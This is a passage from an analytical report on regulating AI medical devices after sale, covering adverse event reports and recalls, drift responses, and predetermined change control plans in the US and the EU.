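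A blood glucose monitor and a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes together accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but in their breakdown the four largest product types add up to only 82%. Either way, most of the reports are about products unlike the imaging classifiers that dominate the market. The product code for software that alerts specialists to suspected strokes had only two reports.

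None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. The narratives sometimes changed the interpretation of an event considerably. For example, one glucose monitor user had received a false result after using an expired cartridge of test strips.

In another case, HeartFlow's software for analysing heart scans gave a negative result for a patient who later had severe chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The company investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software. It had good grounds for reporting an injury, because the FDA's definition of "caused or contributed" includes user error, though Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong category. The category's weakness is that it does not show whether the model, the input or a person was at fault.

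### What recalls add

Recalls are a second source of evidence, because a manufacturer can find a fault through its own testing even if no hospital complains. In the US, a recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, so hospitals don't always have to stop using the product.

In their 2025 study, Lee and colleagues covered recalls in the FDA's database up to November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered a similar list up to August 2024 and added safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries.

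| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Main problems | Diagnostic or measurement errors in 109 of 182 recall events; delay or loss of function in 44 | Problems with use for 12 recalled devices, software for 11 and output for 10 |
| Time from authorisation | 43.4% of recall events within 12 months | Median of 458 days |

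The problems differ partly because Lee and colleagues used the causes that manufacturers gave for recalls, while Ren and colleagues coded problems from adverse event reports and safety notices. A recall that covered several devices counted once for each device, so the 182 events are not all separate faults.

Lee and colleagues found that the share of recalls in the first year was about double that reported for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This suggests that better testing before sale could prevent some recalls, but the study was observational, so other differences between the devices could explain the result. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices and accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department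 could not confirm the study's figures.

The newer study gives weaker support for the link with clinical evidence. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high. In the same study, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of stand-alone software products. Some of that gap may reflect hardware faults unrelated to AI. Manufacturers can also fix stand-alone software through updates that nobody labels as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count those.

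### Why few reports do not mean few errors

Ren and colleagues' data show that the reporting systems miss problems. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had neither an adverse event report in the US database nor a European safety notice. The researchers matched records by manufacturer and product name, so they may have missed some reports or notices, but about half is a large share for products with problems serious enough to cause a recall.

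The expected number of errors is also far higher than the number of reports. The chest X-ray classifier in the example would miss more cases in six months than the 943 events that Babic and colleagues found for all AI devices over 14 years. Most of its misses would not be reportable malfunctions, and many would never be discovered. Doctors may also stop using unhelpful software without complaining to its manufacturer.

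No one can calculate an error rate from the reports either, because the database does not record how often hospitals use each device. Ten reports could concern a product used on ten million patients or one used on a thousand. A product may have many reports because its manufacturer is particularly diligent about reporting. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that failed to reach the intended recipients.

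### ECRI's voluntary network and survey

On 25 August, ECRI (2026) announced that its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports on medical technology since 1972, would explicitly accept reports about AI. Health professionals and organisations can report wrong outputs, malfunctions and near misses confidentially and for free. ECRI investigates the reports, shares its findings with the submitters, and warns manufacturers, health care providers and regulators if it identifies a safety risk.

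The network lets hospitals report an error that someone caught before it reached a patient, which fills a gap in the US rules. It also covers AI tools that are not medical devices. But it does not replace mandatory reporting, and it depends on staff recognising the error and taking the time to report it.

Along with the announcement, ECRI published a survey of 124 people. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or 11 people, reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

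The large share who were unsure is perhaps the most useful result, since most respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whose work includes knowing about such errors. The survey does not measure how often diagnostic classifiers are wrong. Respondents most often encountered AI that writes up consultations (37%), followed by decision support in patient records and chatbots (31% each). ECRI's announcement does not describe a random sample, and the answers record respondents' beliefs rather than confirmed errors. Even in a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the 9% figure would run from about 5% to 15%.

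### Whether AI needs its own reporting categories

Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA should collect information that individual event reports cannot provide. They propose that manufacturers report every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use have substantially changed. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients receive similar results, and regulators could ask for performance by demographic group.

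These reports would help detect drift, but they would be a considerable burden for a company with many products and hospitals. A manufacturer also cannot report a change in patients that it does not know about. Merely listing every new scanner or patient group would produce a lot of paperwork about changes that do not affect accuracy.

They also suggest an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This would make the database more accurate but delay warnings, because investigators may need months to decide whether a missed diagnosis came from the model, a badly positioned image, a connection fault or the clinician. The current rules sensibly allow manufacturers to report a suspicion first and correct the record later.

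A few additional fields in the existing forms would be much cheaper. For a missed diagnosis, the most useful would be:

- the software version, score and threshold;
- the scanner model;
- whether the clinician saw the software's result before reading the image;
- how doctors established the true diagnosis.

These details would let investigators find patterns, such as a cluster of misses from one scanner, though they would not show who was at fault. "AI error" would be a poor category by itself, because the person filing the report often cannot know whether the AI was responsible.

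For ordinary misses, reporting a rise in the error rate makes more sense than reporting each error. The IVDR's trend rule already requires this for sample-based tests, and legislators could extend its wording to imaging software under the MDR. In the US, the FDA has let certain manufacturers submit quarterly summaries of malfunctions since August 2018, and 552 of the 903 devices in Ren and colleagues' study were eligible. The FDA could add the number of confirmed cases checked and the number missed to those summaries. The main drawback is that manufacturers would need confirmed diagnoses to supply these figures.

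## Changing a model after it is on sale

A manufacturer has to act if it finds that its classifier misses twice as many cases as declared. If a manufacturer has reason to believe that its device no longer conforms to the MDR, Article 10(12) requires it to correct, withdraw or recall the device immediately. US quality system rules also require corrective action. The most thorough remedy is often to retrain the model on newer images. But a retrained model can give a different result for any patient, so the FDA or a notified body may have to review it before release.

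### Four ways to respond to a decline

The software in the sample monitoring plan flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose its sensitivity is only 80% on images from a new scanner. If a hospital uses this scanner for 1,000 X-rays a week, 20 of which show a collapsed lung, the software would miss four cases a week instead of two.

The manufacturer can restrict use by telling hospitals to switch the software off for images from the new scanner. This takes effect within a day and keeps the software in use for the other scanners, but radiologists lose its help with the affected images.

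The manufacturer can also move the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold for the new scanner brings sensitivity back to 90% but cuts specificity to 85%. Each week, the hospital then finds two more collapsed lungs and gets 98 more false alarms. That may be acceptable for a few months if the condition is dangerous. A new threshold works best when all the scores have shifted but still rank patients correctly, as with Google's mammography classifier in London. If the new images hide the signs of disease, no threshold will restore the lost accuracy.

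Retraining may restore both figures, but it needs many confirmed cases from the new scanner. It can also make the model worse on images it used to handle well, especially if the new training set contains few images from older scanners.

Withdrawing the software is the right response if its errors are dangerous and cannot be fixed quickly, but hospitals then lose its correct flags.

### Locked models, releases and continuous learning

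A locked model gives the same output for the same image until someone changes the software. Some manufacturers retrain their models, test them and send customers a new version, which is locked until the next release. A model that keeps learning in use adjusts automatically as data from new patients arrive.

Continuous learning could correct for drift sooner, but it leaves no fixed version to test unless the software holds each update for testing. It can also reinforce the model's mistakes. If the software learns from the reports of radiologists who defer to its results, a case it misses enters the training data as a healthy patient. From 2 August 2028, Article 15(4) of the AI Act will require manufacturers of such systems to eliminate or reduce this kind of feedback as far as possible.

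Updates can also differ between hospitals. A local version may suit a hospital's scanners better, but each version needs its own test, and few hospitals have enough confirmed cases to run one.

### When a change needs a new US application

For a device with 510(k) clearance, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new 510(k) before any change, including an improvement, that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and before any major change in intended use. For class III devices, 21 CFR 814.39(a) generally requires a supplementary application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, significant or not. For smaller changes, such as a security patch that doesn't affect the results, a manufacturer usually only has to document the change in its quality system.

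Under FDA guidance from 2017, a software change generally needs no new 510(k) if it only returns a device to its cleared specification. Retraining that raises sensitivity from 80% back to 90% is hard to justify on this basis, because the retrained model could make new errors in other patients even if its overall sensitivity recovers.

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

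### The three parts of a PCCP

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. Unlike the statute, this guidance is not binding.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. For example, "retrain on images from scanners that meet a stated minimum quality" could be acceptable, but "improve the model" would be too vague. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update, whether updates install automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version. The agency suggests limiting how far automatic updates may change the model.

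The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for installing updates. The manufacturer has to choose its test data and pass marks in advance, and compare each new version with the original as well as with the one before it. The comparison with the original is needed because small losses add up. If each release were compared only with the previous one and allowed to be two percentage points less sensitive, five releases could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% and still pass every test.

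The protocol should also commit the manufacturer to dropping a change after an "unresolvable" failure. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that a manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if a batch of corrupted images caused the failure, but this exception also gives a manufacturer a reason to look for excuses after a bad result.

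In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Adding a scanner and lowering the threshold might each cause a tolerable number of extra false alarms, but together they might cause too many.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan can be. Under its plan, the maker of a skin-lesion program may add smartphones whose cameras meet a set minimum, but not a thermal camera or a version for patients to use themselves. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new application even though the change itself was in the plan. A device with a significant unauthorised change outside the plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek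 an injunction.

### Versions and labels

Baumhardt found few differences between the draft of April 2023 and the final guidance of December 2024. The FDA widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general, added unintended bias to the impact assessment, and replaced "real-world monitoring" with broader plans for surveillance after sale. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reported that the agency had also added a section on managing versions of the plan. The current text, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts. The agency issued it in August 2025 without listing the changes on its web page. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the current text as covering the same main subjects, including labelling, quality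 systems and the changes that still need a new application.

Each plan has a title and version number, which the FDA cites in its authorisation letter. A manufacturer will generally need a new submission to change the plan itself. In any later submission for the device, it should summarise the updates it has already made, although the FDA doesn't intend to review them again.

When a device has a predetermined change control plan, section 515C requires a company using it as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A classifier could therefore improve through several updates without raising the standard for later products, until the FDA clears the improved version through a new submission.

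The agency recommends that the label mention the plan and, after an update, describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It advises against listing changes the manufacturer has not yet made, because a hospital might think its version already works with a new scanner. A binding rule also requires a new identifier for each new version of a device that must carry a unique device identifier.

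### Significant changes and substantial modifications in the EU

The MDR has no equivalent of a PCCP. Its transitional rules for older products stop applying to a product after a "significant change" to the product's design or intended purpose. Under MDCG 2020-3, the Medical Device Coordination Group's non-binding guidance on these rules, a change to an algorithm generally counts as significant.

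For products with an MDR certificate, the manufacturer's duties depend on the risk class. Under Annex IX, the notified body must approve any change to a class III device that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. For class IIa and most class IIb devices, the manufacturer must inform the notified body of planned substantial changes to its quality system or product range. The manufacturer's contract with the notified body and that body's procedures largely determine which model changes it must submit, so two companies with similar classifiers may face different requirements.

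Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a static model. One of the five authors works for Philips, a device manufacturer, but the incentive they describe is plausible. A company that expects months of review for every retraining will retrain less often, even when it knows performance has fallen.

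*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, a 2024 comparison of the EU and US systems, points out that the EU deals with continual learning in the AI Act. From 2 August 2028, the act will require a new conformity assessment for a "substantial modification" of a classifier. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the manufacturer determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. If a manufacturer instead updates its classifier in releases, the ones it planned in the original assessment probably fall outside the definition and need no new assessment.

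The AI Act's exception for planned changes doesn't affect the MDR. A planned retraining could avoid a new assessment under the AI Act but still need the notified body's approval under the MDR, so planning ahead will bring European manufacturers little benefit unless the MDR changes too.

Hospitals can also take on a manufacturer's duties by changing a device. Article 16 of the MDR already imposes these duties if a modification may affect the device's compliance, and Article 25 of the AI Act will do the same for substantial modifications. A hospital should therefore be wary of retraining a purchased model or moving its threshold outside the range in the instructions.

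### Change plans in COM(2025) 1023

The Commission's proposal would bring a version of the PCCP into EU device law. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that need no prior notification, those that need no prior approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would agree on a change control plan. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that the manufacturer could then make the agreed changes to the device or its quality system without fresh approval. According to Trevino, the streamlined change rules would also apply to sample-based tests. MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports the streamlined rules.

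Parliament could still alter the proposed change plans. Its rapporteur's draft report of 1 July contained more than 130 amendments. Freyer and colleagues considered that draft and discuss its amendments on expert panels and hospital-built devices, but they discuss no amendment that would remove the change plans. Until the reform becomes law, manufacturers cannot rely on such a plan under the MDR.

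Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but point out that they cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate. They want guidance on the evidence and monitoring that other changes would need. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators coordinate their rules, has finalised principles and key elements for such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The principles are not binding, but they could help a manufacturer write one plan for several markets.

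### Retraining for a new scanner

Suppose the manufacturer of the chest X-ray software expected hospitals to buy new scanners and wrote a plan before launch. The limits below are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain on images from new scanners that meet a stated minimum quality |
| Fixed test set | 400 collapsed lungs from the new scanner, 400 from older ones, and several thousand X-rays without the condition, all from hospitals that supply no training images |
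| Minimum sensitivity | 354 of the 400 new-scanner cases |
| Minimum specificity | 93% on new and older scanners |
| Subgroup check | For women, men and patients scanned on older machines, the confidence interval must rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in sensitivity compared with the old version |
| Going back | Restore the old version if a hospital's check of 20 confirmed cases finds fewer than 15, or the quarterly sample of 69 cases contains 12 or more misses |

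Detecting 354 of 400 cases gives a sensitivity of 88.5%, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 85%. A retrained model has about an 86% chance of passing this part of the test if its true sensitivity is 90%, and less than a 3% chance if it is 85%.

Going back to the old version doesn't solve the original problem, because that version misses one in five collapsed lungs on the new scanner. So the plan should also include an instruction for hospitals to stop using the software on that scanner once the old version is back in use. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider rerunning earlier patients' images on an updated model. This could find patients whose slow-growing cancer the old version missed, though it would usually come too late for a collapsed lung.

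The manufacturer might also want the software to detect pneumonia. The 400 collapsed lungs provide no evidence about pneumonia, which needs its own reference standard, and missing it has different consequences. In a very similar FDA example, software that checks the position of feeding tubes has a plan that covers additional X-ray machines and higher sensitivity. The manufacturer still needs a new application when it trains the model to find collapsed lungs, even though the sensitivity and specificity are the same as for the original function.

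| Rules | Retraining for the new scanner | Adding pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| US, with the plan above | No new application if the manufacturer follows the plan | New application |
| US, without a plan | Probably a new 510(k) | New application |
| MDR, binding now | Review by the notified body likely, depending on its contract and procedures | Review by the notified body, because the intended purpose changes |
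| AI Act, from 2 August 2028 | No new assessment if planned in advance | New assessment |
| COM(2025) 1023, proposal only | No fresh approval if an agreed plan covers it | Probably approval first |

### How many devices have a plan

Almarie and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. US companies made 17 of the 28. The FDA finished its PCCP guidance only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

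*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* gives one of the more detailed public accounts of a plan in use. It covers Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The plan specified the permitted changes and a protocol for making them. The updated model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on a locked set of patients who were not in the training data, and checked that no subgroup did worse than under the previous version. These rules are close to those in the table, although a hospital would also want to know when the manufacturer would go back to the old version.

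### Whether plans make safe updating faster

*Predetermined Change Control Plans* makes the usual argument that if regulators approve changes in advance, manufacturers submit fewer applications and improvements reach patients sooner. This is true for changes in the plan. They avoid a 510(k) review, which the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. But the manufacturer still has to collect evidence. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 400 collapsed lungs means checking about 20,000 X-rays, which would take two radiologists a combined 670 hours if each spent a minute on every image. The plan also doesn't help with a decline in performance that the manufacturer did not foresee.

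The safety of the faster updates depends partly on how often the manufacturer uses the same test set. Suppose it trains ten new versions, each with a true sensitivity of only 85%. Each has less than a 3% chance of reaching the 354 out of 400 needed to pass. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is nearly a quarter. Versions of the same model tend to make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but still higher than for a single attempt. Developers can also learn from each failure which cases the model has to get right.

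The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this, but it does not limit the number of attempts. The problem could also affect generative AI. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the agency's discussion paper suggests rerunning benchmarks on modified devices, and a benchmark that never changes has the same weakness.

Using a new test set for each model update would avoid inflated results but make versions harder to compare. A better plan would keep the old set for comparing versions and apply the pass mark to new cases. An outside organisation could hold the new cases and tell the manufacturer only whether the model passed. The plan should also limit the number of attempts.

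Another objection is that the public sees little of the plans. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will learn about updates, but manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. After authorisation, the manufacturer of a 510(k) device can record an update in its own quality system without sending the results to the FDA. The agency may not see them until an inspection or the next submission, and outside researchers may never see them.

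The FDA could fix much of this by asking for a short public entry for each update, with the version number, the date, the test results and the number of attempts. Manufacturers following their plans already have these figures, so the entry would take little extra work. The EU has even more reason to require one, because a change plan agreed with the notified body would probably stay in that body's file, which buyers rarely see.
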